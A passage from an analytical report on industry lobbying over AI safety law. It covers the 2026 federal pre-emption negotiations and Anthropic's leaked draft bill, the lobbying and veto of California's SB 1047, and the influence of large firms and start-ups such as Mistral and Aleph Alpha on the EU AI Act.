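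This is better evidence of influence than the 2025 vote. The June and July texts are both public, the critics asked for less pre-emption, and the sponsors themselves linked the changes to feedback, though politicians have an incentive to say they listened. The win was only partial, as ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised the bill for still overriding state safeguards and giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

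In the Senate, Cruz was now negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Their draft would override state laws, but it would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). This was a large concession from Cruz, whose 2025 ban imposed no duties on companies. The 2025 defeat probably contributed, as did newer fears about AI. A departing Anthropic researcher's warnings had alarmed some lawmakers, as *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) describes.

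By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until the lame-duck session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic opposed the 2025 ban and seemed to side with the coalition. In June 2026 it asked Congress not to block state AI rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Quartz (2026) reported that it also wanted mandatory independent testing and wanted the government to be able to block or delay dangerous models.

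On October 16 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would have let the government block a model only if the Commerce Department convinced a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of serious harm. Serious harm meant more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, caused by a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model. The draft would also have overridden some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, nearly the same three subjects as in the FRONTIER Act.

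The critics objected mainly to what Anthropic offered in exchange. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made a dangerous release harder to prevent. Independent evaluators would only have had to register with the Commerce Department. They would not have needed a license or had to meet any standard of work, and the companies they checked could have paid them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry", according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

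Anthony Cimino, who heads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that a few congressional offices had wanted to see the company's ideas in legislative form, and that the draft didn't include everything the company hoped would become law. His reply has some merit, since lobbyists often supply text on request and the damage thresholds match those in California's laws. But Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company circulating a bill shows lawmakers what it is asking for, and that they will treat the bill as a starting point. A weak opening offer from the developer best known for supporting regulation could make stronger proposals look extreme.

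Within four days of the leak, Anthropic told lawmakers that the pre-emption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The critics' influence is fairly clear here, because the company had been circulating the text and promised to change it only after they objected. But the critics got much less than they wanted. Mowshowitz complained that the company was addressing specific concerns at the margins while ignoring what was wrong with the bill as a whole.

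They could object only because someone leaked the draft, which until then had been seen by just a handful of congressional offices. Amodei said on December 7 that he had not read the document himself and that his staff had gone beyond what he intended, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

### Floor or ceiling

Congress had not overridden state AI laws by early December 2026, and the November election made it less likely to do so on the industry's terms, because Democrats take control of the House in January. On November 19 Trahan announced that the FRONTIER Act would switch to "floor preemption", under which a state could keep any law that protects people more than the federal one does. Carson had asked for almost exactly this in June, but Trahan made the change only after her party had won the House, so it can't be credited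 to ARI alone.

With a floor, the bill may lose its industry support, because companies want pre-emption so that they can follow one set of rules, and a floor would let each state keep adding stricter ones. CCIA estimates that overriding state laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal budget through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), this figure rests on the group's own assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI. Trahan has not yet released the full text, and it is unclear who would decide whether a state law is more protective.

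## Industry lobbying: California's vetoed safety bill, SB 1047

The technology companies and investors who fought SB 1047 lost every committee and floor vote on the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. The next year, by contrast, supporters of the proposed federal ban on state AI laws came close to winning and then lost the Senate vote by 99 to 1.

SB 1047 would have imposed safety duties on developers of frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. People who think industry decides AI policy whenever it mobilizes often cite the veto, and Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) attributes it to "a tech industry pressure campaign". Their case is strong because large majorities of legislators had voted for the bill, a poll showed wide public support, and some of the field's most famous scientists had endorsed it. Its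 author had also rewritten it to meet companies' objections, but most of the industry still opposed it, and the governor sided with them.

### What the bill required

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million. It also covered models that a developer made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data), if this took a very large amount of computing power and cost over $10 million. A start-up that spent $2 million adapting another company's model would have had no duties under the bill.

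The duties were meant to prevent "critical harm". This included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from an AI system that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

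SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft, be able to promptly shut down every copy it controlled, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the company would test for the risk of critical harm and when it would shut the model down. Companies could choose the details, but they had to publish the protocol, with limited redactions, and follow it. They also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and they could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill would also have required developers to undergo an annual outside audit from 2026 and to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

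The attorney general would have enforced these requirements in court. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training ($10 million if that cost was $100 million), and up to 30% for later violations. Judges could also have awarded damages. In deciding whether a company had taken reasonable care, they would have considered the quality of its protocol and how closely the company had followed it. Unlike the Illinois privacy law, the bill gave the public no new right to sue.

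Under SB 1047, companies could not have stopped employees or contractors from reporting violations to the attorney general or the labor commissioner, or punished them for doing so. The same protection would have covered warnings that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law. Developers would also have had to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

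### What companies won before the veto

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), the March version of the bill would have created a new state body to oversee the development of these models. The proposed body became the Frontier Model Division, one of the opponents' main targets.

On July 23, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee. The company, which would have had to comply with the bill, offered to support it if legislators made a long list of changes. It wanted the bill to hold companies responsible if a catastrophe happened, rather than prescribe safety measures in advance. It argued mainly that nobody yet knew the best practices. Anthropic's own safety policy was less than a year old, and the company had found many ambiguities in it when first applying it to a product.

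The committee passed the bill on August 15 with amendments that met some of these requests.

| Anthropic's request | Final bill |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but an existing agency took over some of its powers, and a nine-member board remained |
| Limit enforcement before any harm occurs | Penalties only for actual harm or an imminent threat, but the attorney general could seek a court order earlier |
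| Make the quality of a company's protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | Adopted |
| Drop uniform pricing rules for AI developers and cloud providers | Adopted |
| Remove the threat of perjury charges | Adopted |
| Remove identity checks on customers who buy large amounts of computing power | Checks kept |
| Allow 15 days to report safety incidents | Still 72 hours |
| Take contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Rules for contractors eased but kept |
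| Delete the catch-all category of critical harm | Kept |

In a letter to Newsom on August 21, Anthropic (2024) called the amended bill "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It now thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs but was not certain, and it never formally supported the bill.

Other companies had also asked for some of these changes, so Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit. Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, writes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that start-ups and larger companies had objected to the pricing rule. The limit on penalties is easier to trace to Anthropic. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) attributes it to the company and calls it the most significant amendment, one that greatly reduced the bill's power to protect the public. The Los Angeles Times' *This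 controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) reports that Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account.

Some concessions addressed complaints that misdescribed the bill. Opponents claimed that developers would have to prove that their models could never cause a catastrophe. The bill required "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean certainty, but Wiener replaced the phrase with "reasonable care", a standard courts already use in ordinary lawsuits. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail just for failing to foresee misuse. Brookings points out that perjury requires a deliberate lie, but the amendments also removed the perjury clause.

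The opponents were right about other problems. In the May version, a developer could have stayed liable no matter how much someone else altered its model. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, warned that the shutdown rule would kill open-source AI (models anyone can download and modify) because developers can't switch off copies they no longer control. A June amendment had partly dealt with this, but the wording remained ambiguous until August.

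Not every amendment weakened the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described its own changes in June as strengthening it, and the August amendments made the rules for auditors binding.

The concessions did little to reduce the opposition. Russell Wald of Stanford's AI institute said the August changes were "more about optics than substance". On the day Anthropic wrote its favorable letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. Even if Newsom had signed the bill, companies would have considerably influenced its text.

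### Who was on each side

Wiener's main allies were advocacy groups. The bill's sponsors included the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, Economic Security California Action, and Encode, a group founded by young activists. These groups had different aims. According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill, the economic security group wanted the benefits of AI to be widely shared and came up with CalCompute, a publicly owned computing cluster for academics and others who can't afford their own. The final bill combined CalCompute with the safety rules.

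Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies modern AI, signed a letter urging Newsom to approve the bill (MPR News, 2024). Fran Drescher, president of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and the film director J.J. Abrams signed another (Los Angeles Times, *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*, 2024). Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops AI models, described the decision as a "tough call" but supported the bill. Supporters made over 4,000 calls and collected 7,000 petition signatures, and a YouGov poll cited by Fortune (2024) found nearly 80% support.

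Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California* cites a Senate tally of more than 150 organizations and individuals against the bill, over three times as many as supported it. The opponents included OpenAI, Meta and Google, business associations, San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups. A partner at the firm warned on a podcast that the bill would set a precedent for other states. The possibility of a precedent helps explain the effort that national companies put into a state bill. California has often shaped national policy on emissions and digital privacy (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

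Opponents used public events and hired lobbyists. Y Combinator hosted an event in July where founders questioned Wiener. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's main AI research team, turned up unannounced to attack the bill. Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist and confidant of Newsom, according to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*. KQED reported that OpenAI had hired its first lobbyist in Sacramento, the state capital.

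Nobody can say what the campaign cost. California makes organizations that lobby report their total spending each quarter and the bills they worked on, but not how much they spent on each bill. Podcasts and social media posts, which were a large part of this campaign, don't count as lobbying.

### Nine votes and a veto

The votes below come from the bill tracker FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

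| Date in 2024 | Body | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2 | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9 | 0 |
| April 23 | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11 | 0 |
| May 16 | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5 | 0 |
| May 21 | Full Senate | 32 | 1 |
| June 18 | Assembly Privacy Committee | 8 | 0 |
| July 2 | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9 | 1 |
| August 15 | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11 | 3 |
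| August 28 | Full Assembly | 48 | 16 |
| August 29 | Full Senate, on the amended bill | 30 | 9 |

The number of senators voting against the bill grew from one to nine while the bill was getting weaker. The industry campaign is the most likely reason, since most of it took place between the two Senate votes. In the Assembly, 15 members didn't vote. A California bill needs a majority of all members, so not voting has the same effect as voting no but offends the bill's author less.

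The margins may also exaggerate how much legislators wanted the bill. Many people in Sacramento expected a veto, and Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, predicted one publicly. A legislator who expected the governor to block the bill could vote for something popular without being held responsible for its effects, though nobody has shown how many did so.

Two other bills from that session are better evidence of industry influence than the votes on SB 1047. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan shelved a bill against discrimination by AI systems after the Senate drastically cut it back. Nearly 100 companies had opposed it, including the dating app Bumble and the drug maker Pfizer. Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal proposed a bill to fine social media companies up to $1 million for harming children. The Senate's amendments closely followed Meta's recommendations,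 and Lowenthal shelved the bill, saying the amendments had "completely changed" its intent. Bauer-Kahan tried again in 2025 but held her bill back after companies objected, according to Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025).

### How opponents reached the governor

White and Korte (2024) reported in Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* that critics put more of their hopes in Newsom each time the bill advanced. Opponents hired prominent lobbying firms, some of whose principals had ties to him. Ron Conway, an investor and major Democratic donor who had supported both Newsom and Wiener, opposed the bill. So did Nancy Pelosi, the former US House speaker, who is close to Newsom and praised him less than an hour after the veto.

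White and Korte's sources mostly attribute the veto to what Newsom stood to lose. Catie Stewart, a consultant who used to work for Wiener, said that angering technology donors is "a scary thing" for someone considering a presidential campaign. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, pointed out that the technology industry causes the largest swings in the state's income tax revenue, and called Newsom "actually quite risk-averse".

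Participants on both sides credited the industry with the veto. Teri Olle, whose group co-sponsored the bill, said its failure showed the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry". The investor Marc Andreessen publicly thanked Newsom (Roll Call, 2024). *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation* (Brice, 2024) describes Andreessen Horowitz's part in the fight as a "winning crusade". But both the bill's defeated supporters and the lobbyists who opposed it would tend to see it this way.

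The report shows that opponents had access to Newsom and that he had reasons to listen. It doesn't describe a meeting, call or message that changed his mind, and it calls the veto one of his least surprising decisions of the year. If he was always going to veto the bill, the campaign influenced him much less than it seems to have.

### Newsom's stated reason

In his veto message, Newsom argued that the bill regulated models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them, so it would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. According to SiliconANGLE's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom shoots down divisive AI safety bill SB 1047* (2024), he said it should have considered whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. He also thought the bill overlooked dangerous smaller models, according to CSET,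 a Georgetown University research center.

Some evidence suggests that Newsom's stated reason for the veto was sincere. Critics such as Ng had been making the same argument for months, and Newsom was not hostile to AI rules in general. He signed 17 other AI bills in the weeks around the veto, including a ban on political deepfakes and a law that gives performers more control over their digital likenesses, which the actors' union supported. Most of these laws regulate uses of AI, the approach he said he preferred.

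But the list of 17 bills fits the industry explanation almost as well, because none of them gave the largest developers the broad safety duties and penalties that SB 1047 would have. Newsom's argument about smaller models was also a reason to extend the bill. Mowshowitz objected that the bill mainly required companies spending $100 million on a model to publish and follow a safety plan of their own choosing.

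Newsom's conduct before the veto is harder to reconcile with an objection to the bill's design. Wiener told KQED that the governor's office never engaged with his while the bill was moving through the legislature, although Newsom had met several of its fiercest critics, including Andreessen Horowitz and Stanford professors. If Newsom wanted a better-designed bill, he could have asked for changes during those seven months. His office said it does not usually comment on pending legislation, but that would not have ruled out a private request. In 2025 he signed another Wiener bill that also singled out frontier models, which suggests he could accept regulation of the largest models.

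### The economy and Newsom's career

Newsom had told a close friend, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, that California dominated AI and that he didn't "want to lose that competitiveness". He had rejected restrictions on self-driving trucks for similar reasons. In his veto message, he noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are based in the state.

If Newsom vetoed the bill to protect tax revenue and jobs, the veto may still reflect industry power, but in a different form from lobbying. The companies would have mattered because of their size, and he would probably have done the same if they had hired fewer lobbyists. Wiener's allies would have had little chance in either case. Dür gives a similar example of European officials drafting farm policy with the farm lobby's reaction in mind. Whether the influence came from size or lobbying matters to a company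 deciding whether to hire lobbyists for the next bill, and to its opponents if they hope that exposing lobbyists will be enough.

Whether presidential ambition influenced the veto is harder to test, because politicians rarely admit to such motives. It would have given Newsom reasons both to sign and to veto, since polls favored the bill but signing it might have angered donors. His spokesperson said the governor "rejects the friend-or-enemy framing about the tech industry" and could protect the public while encouraging innovation.

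### Experts and fellow Democrats

Experts disagreed in public, which made it easier to defend either signing or vetoing the bill. Fortune reported in July 2024 that Hinton and Bengio supported it, while Ng, Li and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed it. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, told KQED that many people in Sacramento couldn't judge the bill's technical effects. With so many people in the industry calling it dangerous, they may have thought a veto was safer. A cautious official could equally have given more weight to the scientists warning of mass casualties, but the caution Kousser describes favored the industry.

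Some of the experts had a financial interest. LeCun worked for a company that opposed the bill, and an opinion article in The Guardian complained that Li had criticized the bill without disclosing that Andreessen Horowitz had backed her billion-dollar start-up. Newsom chose Li as one of the leaders of an expert panel on AI safeguards, which he announced alongside the veto. Li replied to White and Korte's questions that excluding people who build AI would also be odd. Her concern about open-source models had some basis in the bill's text, so her financial interest isn't a good reason to dismiss it. The bill's supporters had interests too. Musk, for example, owned a competitor of OpenAI.

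Members of Congress gave Newsom political cover for a veto. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on August 7, saying that she rarely contacted the state legislature (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). On August 15, she and seven other California Democrats asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. Four days later, signers of a letter to the Assembly's speaker acknowledged that the amendments had improved the bill but still saw "substantial problems". Lofgren also contacted other lawmakers before a key vote. Pelosi told KQED that the bill was "as well-intentioned as it is ill-informed".

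Pelosi's critics suspected that she opposed the bill to help her daughter, who might have run against Wiener for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Pelosi said her position "has nothing to do with elections". Transformer's article, which is openly hostile to the veto, notes that Google was a major donor to Lofgren and two other signers. Several signers also represent districts where AI companies have their headquarters, so they would have had reason to oppose the bill without any donations. Lofgren argued that Congress should handle the issue, but by December 2026 it had not passed a law on frontier models.

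These Democrats probably mattered more than any single lobbyist. Most of the legislature's Democrats had backed the bill, and the letters let Newsom side with one group of Democrats over another instead of with companies against his own party. But Kovacevich and others based their predictions of a veto on his record, and the letters may only have made it easier for him to do what he already wanted.

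### Why winning the legislature was not enough

The governor is a veto point, a person or body whose refusal alone can stop a law. Wiener had to win nine votes and then Newsom's signature, so his opponents could still stop the bill after losing every vote. Legislators can override a veto with two-thirds of each house, but the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) called overrides unusual. An override would have taken 27 votes in the Senate, where the bill had 30, and 54 in the Assembly, where it had 48. Democrats would also have had to defy their own governor, and no override vote took place.

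Calls and polls, the supporters' main assets, also had less influence on Newsom than on legislators, most of whom would face California voters again. Newsom was in his second and final term as governor. If he ran for president, he would need donors and voters across the country. Most of them had never heard of SB 1047, but the investors who had fought it would remember his decision.

Wiener had also used the August amendments to win over Anthropic and the Assembly. The text was final once the bill reached Newsom on September 9, so Wiener could no longer offer him changes. In 2025 Wiener based a new bill on recommendations from the expert report Newsom had requested, according to the California Governor's Office (2025), and Newsom signed the bill.

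## Industry lobbying and its rivals: the EU AI Act

California's technology companies needed only the governor's veto to stop SB 1047, and they got it. No one person in the European Union can veto a law. The European Commission proposes a bill, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each amend it. Negotiators from all three then settle the final text in closed meetings called trilogues. Lobbyists therefore find it hard to kill a bill, but they get several chances to change it.

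The AI Act went through all of these stages between 2020 and 2024. It grades AI systems by the risk of each use. A few uses are illegal, "high-risk" ones such as hiring carry strict duties, and most others carry few or none. Companies lobbied heavily on the Act, but those with the biggest budgets lost some of the arguments they cared about most, and two European start-ups may have achieved more. Critics still often cite the Act as proof that industry decides AI policy.

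### Before the first draft

The Commission began taking advice on AI years before it proposed a law, some of it from a high-level expert group. Industry representatives dominated that group, according to *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (2023) by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels watchdog that investigates and campaigns against corporate lobbying. One member, the ethics professor Thomas Metzinger, proposed red lines against AI that people can no longer understand or control, but the watchdog says his colleagues did not take him seriously.

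Companies also lobbied the Commission to let developers check their own high-risk systems, and its April 2021 proposal largely did. High-risk systems, an estimated 10 to 15% of all AI, would need a "conformity assessment" before going on sale, but developers could assess most of them themselves. The watchdog attributes this to lobbying. However, the Commission might have chosen this method anyway, because it had modeled the bill on the EU's product safety laws, many of which already rely on manufacturers' own checks.

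In 2020, before drafting a bill, the Commission had also held a public consultation on a White Paper that set out its options. Lake's thesis compares the submissions with the adopted law, using 326 of the 440 position papers. He coded their sentences by theme, sorted the papers into six groups by the themes they stressed, and measured how closely each group's emphasis matched the White Paper and then the Act. The match held up best for the group that wrote about technical governance, such as standards and certification, and fell most for the groups that stressed innovation or the burden on industry. Groups that stressed rights came in between, because lawmakers could turn some of their demands into bans and oversight duties.

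This is only weak evidence of a defeat for business. Companies and business associations made up about 70% of the industry-oriented group, but companies were also among the most numerous members of the technical governance group, which did best. Lake's method also measures which subjects a paper dwells on more than which side it takes, so a company that wanted light oversight and a charity that wanted strict oversight could score alike. The fiercest fight over the Act concerned general-purpose AI, which few people were discussing in 2020.

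### The Council postpones a decision

The 2021 proposal regulated particular uses of AI, so it had no obvious place for a model that people can use for almost anything. After the Slovenian government pointed out this gap in late 2021, the Council worked on a text that would have applied many of the high-risk duties to general-purpose AI. Google objected in July 2022. In September the Business Software Alliance, a trade body for large software companies, asked lawmakers to shift the duties from developers to "deployers", the organizations that put an AI system to use. European business groups made similar arguments, and in October the US government sent its own suggestions.

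The Council compromised late that year. It kept the duties in principle but left their content to the Commission, which would decide within 18 months of the law taking effect. It also exempted developers whose instructions ruled out all high-risk uses.

In *Lobbying in the European Union's AI Act* (Padeiro, 2024), seven national officials who took part in the Council's work described lobbying by Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. One attributed the postponement directly to the companies. Others said the companies had influenced the discussion without getting everything they wanted. All seven mentioned position papers. Some found these useful on technical points that their own ministries struggled with, while others complained that there were so many that they slowed the work. One said Google's representatives had called repeatedly, sometimes on a private phone, with little of substance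 to say.

These interviews are valuable because the officials were in the room, but officials who heard companies argue for a delay may not know whether it would have happened anyway. Governments disagreed about general-purpose AI, and postponing the question was also a way to avoid deadlock. Padeiro's thesis assumes from the start that lobbying had influence, and it gives this possibility too little weight.

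### The Parliament's stricter text

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, just as the Council was finishing its position. Early in 2023 the two members of the European Parliament (MEPs) leading work on the bill, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed adding AI that writes complex text without human oversight to the high-risk category. Axel Voss, a center-right MEP, objected that this "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all".

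Lobbyists responded quickly. In March 2023, MEPs recorded 67 meetings on AI, including seven with the American Chamber of Commerce and four each with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft told the Commission that month to regulate "the risk of the applications and not … the technology", which would have left most duties with its customers. In May, OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, replied that the rules were not negotiable, and Altman withdrew the threat within days.

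The Parliament adopted its position on June 14, 2023. It dropped the idea that general-purpose AI was high-risk by default and created a separate category for "foundation models", which developers train on broad data and others can adapt to many tasks. Their developers would have had to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law;
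- use training data that met quality rules;
- write extensive technical documentation;
- for models that generate content, disclose that a machine made it and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

MEPs also removed the Council's exemption and refused one for open-source models.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) treats the Parliament's text as a lobbying success because it dropped the high-risk label. Others see the text as a defeat for the companies because it imposed many more specific duties than the Council's version. The second reading seems more accurate to me, since the companies spent the next six months trying to undo the text. MEPs such as Voss had also opposed the label, so the Parliament might have dropped it as an internal compromise even without the 67 meetings.

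### What the meeting counts prove

The best-known evidence that industry shaped the Act is a set of counts by Corporate Europe Observatory, which used public records of officials' meetings.

| Who held the meetings | Meetings on AI in 2023 | With companies and trade associations | Share as the watchdog reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEPs (records to October 12) | 277 | 185 | 66% |
| Senior Commission officials (published November 2023) | 97 | 84 | 86% |
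| Senior Commission officials (published March 2024) | Not given | Not given | 78% |

The first two percentages come from a Corporate Europe Observatory press release, which rounded them down. The third comes from Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which gives no total and doesn't explain why the figure fell, though the later count may include meetings from the end of the year. Companies had most of the access by either count. Civil society groups had about one in ten of the MEPs' meetings. They also had 12 of the 97 meetings with senior Commission officials, and academics and research institutes had one. Google had ten meetings with commissioners and their staff. Industry's share of MEPs' meetings had also grown, from 56% in 2019–2022.

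These figures show who could make their case in person, but they are weak evidence of who won. The watchdog counted a meeting if its title or description mentioned AI, so some may not have concerned the Act. Companies that face new duties also have more reason to ask for meetings. Most importantly, 225 of the MEPs' 277 meetings came before the June vote, and the Parliament then adopted the strictest text on general-purpose AI of the whole process.

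Documents that the watchdog obtained from the Swedish government show how Meta used its access. Trilogue negotiators work from a four-column table, with the positions of the Commission, the Parliament and the Council in the first three columns and the agreed text in the fourth. Meta sent member states a 134-page copy of this table with its own wording in the fourth column, under the title "Meta's suggestion", and a justification for each change. It rewrote dozens of articles and sub-articles. An official could paste Meta's wording into a national position, and few charities have the staff to produce anything similar.

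Microsoft also seems to have known what was being discussed in private. In a paper dated October 13, it responded to a plan for separate tiers of foundation models, four days before the press reported the plan.

The largest companies had mixed results. Google, Microsoft and Meta all opposed having to publish a summary of copyrighted training data, but the Act requires one. Google and Microsoft wanted the transparency rules to cover only images, audio and video or "deep fakes", but the Act also requires chatbots to tell users that they are talking to a machine. Microsoft preferred reports on energy efficiency to reports on environmental impact, and it got something close, since developers of general-purpose models must document their energy consumption. The companies also got the outcome they wanted on one major point, though their lobbying may not have caused it. They opposed mandatory checks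 by independent experts, and the final Act left out the Parliament's version of that requirement. The US government had also suggested that experts need only be "sufficiently" independent.

### Who decides what is high-risk

Industry's clearest gain was on the rules for high-risk systems. Under the 2021 proposal, a system was automatically high-risk if its use was on a list that included employment, education and policing. Uber called it "problematic" that this covered all AI used in employment. Snap and Spotify also had complaints.

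Under the Parliament's text, a company could avoid the duties by notifying the authorities that its system posed no significant risk. During the trilogues, the Commission suggested a "filter", a set of conditions under which a system on the list would not count as high-risk. The company would judge whether its system met them. More than a hundred civil society organizations called this a dangerous loophole, and the Parliament's own lawyers warned that it left companies wide room to decide for themselves. Negotiators agreed to the filter in principle in late October 2023.

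This is better evidence of influence than the meeting counts, because companies had asked for the change, each draft moved in their direction, and negotiators went ahead despite a negative legal opinion. Lawmakers may still have had their own reason, since the original list would have covered trivial software, such as a tool that only sorts job applications into folders. Companies also didn't get everything they wanted. A system that profiles people stays high-risk whatever its developer thinks, and a company that uses the filter must register its system in an EU database. Microsoft had wanted to keep its assessments internal and show them to the authorities only on request.

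### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and three governments

The last fight was over foundation models, and it nearly sank the law.

| Date in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late June | More than 150 executives of European companies sign a letter against the Parliament's text |
| October 17 | Spain, chairing the Council, proposes strict duties for the most capable models |
| November 9 | France, Germany and Italy oppose any binding rules on foundation models |
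| November 19 | The three governments propose voluntary codes of conduct in a joint "non-paper", an unofficial position document |
| November 20 | The Commission suggests extra duties only for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations |
| December 7–9 | After about 36 hours of talks, negotiators agree on a threshold of 10^25 |

After the three governments intervened, the Parliament's negotiators walked out of one of the meetings on the Act. European elections were due in June 2024, so a long stalemate could have left no time to pass it.

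Two start-ups, including the French developer Mistral, had urged these governments to resist. Mistral was founded in April 2023 and had 22 employees by early 2024. Its representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department within three months of its founding and dined with President Emmanuel Macron at the Élysée Palace. Another guest, Stanislas Polu of the start-up Dust, wrote afterwards that for the first time in his life he had said something one week and heard the state announce a decision based on it the next. Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, Macron's former digital minister. France's transparency authority had forbidden him to lobby his former government colleagues. O had said in office that "we need more regulation", but at Mistral he argued that the Parliament's rules would effectively prevent European language models.

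The German developer Aleph Alpha had similar access. Between June and November 2023 it met ministers and state secretaries 12 times, including one meeting with Chancellor Olaf Scholz, and its founder attended a cabinet retreat. Lobby papers obtained by the German group LobbyControl show that the company argued for regulating applications of AI but not the models themselves. The German government adopted the same position. Macron also lobbied openly for exemptions for open-source developers such as Mistral, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024).

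The final Act sets two tiers of duties for developers of general-purpose models. All of them must document their models, give information to businesses that build on them, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of their training data, though open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The law presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 operations. When negotiators settled on that figure, GPT-4 was the only model known to exceed it, but later flagship models have passed it too.

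Wang's (王) Peking University undergraduate thesis, *通用人工智能监管决策研究* (2025), follows these negotiations in the most detail. Wang traced the rules on general-purpose AI from June 2022 to December 2023, comparing each draft with lobbying records, company papers and press reports. He concludes that European start-ups influenced the outcome more than the US giants did. Until June 2023, the US companies did most of the lobbying and the Parliament resisted. Mistral and Aleph Alpha began lobbying that summer, and by December most of the Parliament's binding duties had been dropped.

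Wang tested three explanations for this. The first was that the start-ups argued differently, but he found that both sides warned about lost competitiveness and made threats. The second was that officials found the start-ups more credible. The start-ups supplied less technical information than Google or OpenAI, though ministers did treat them as the voice of European innovation. Wang admits that his evidence for this is indirect. He considers the third explanation, access, the best supported. The start-ups could talk to their own heads of government, who then defended the same position in the Council.

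The timing fits, but Wang underestimates how much contact the US companies had with national governments. He found few records of it, yet the Swedish documents show Google, Microsoft and Meta sending detailed papers to member states, and officials in Padeiro's study described being approached constantly. The start-ups' advantage seems to have been access to leaders who could overrule the civil servants handling the file.

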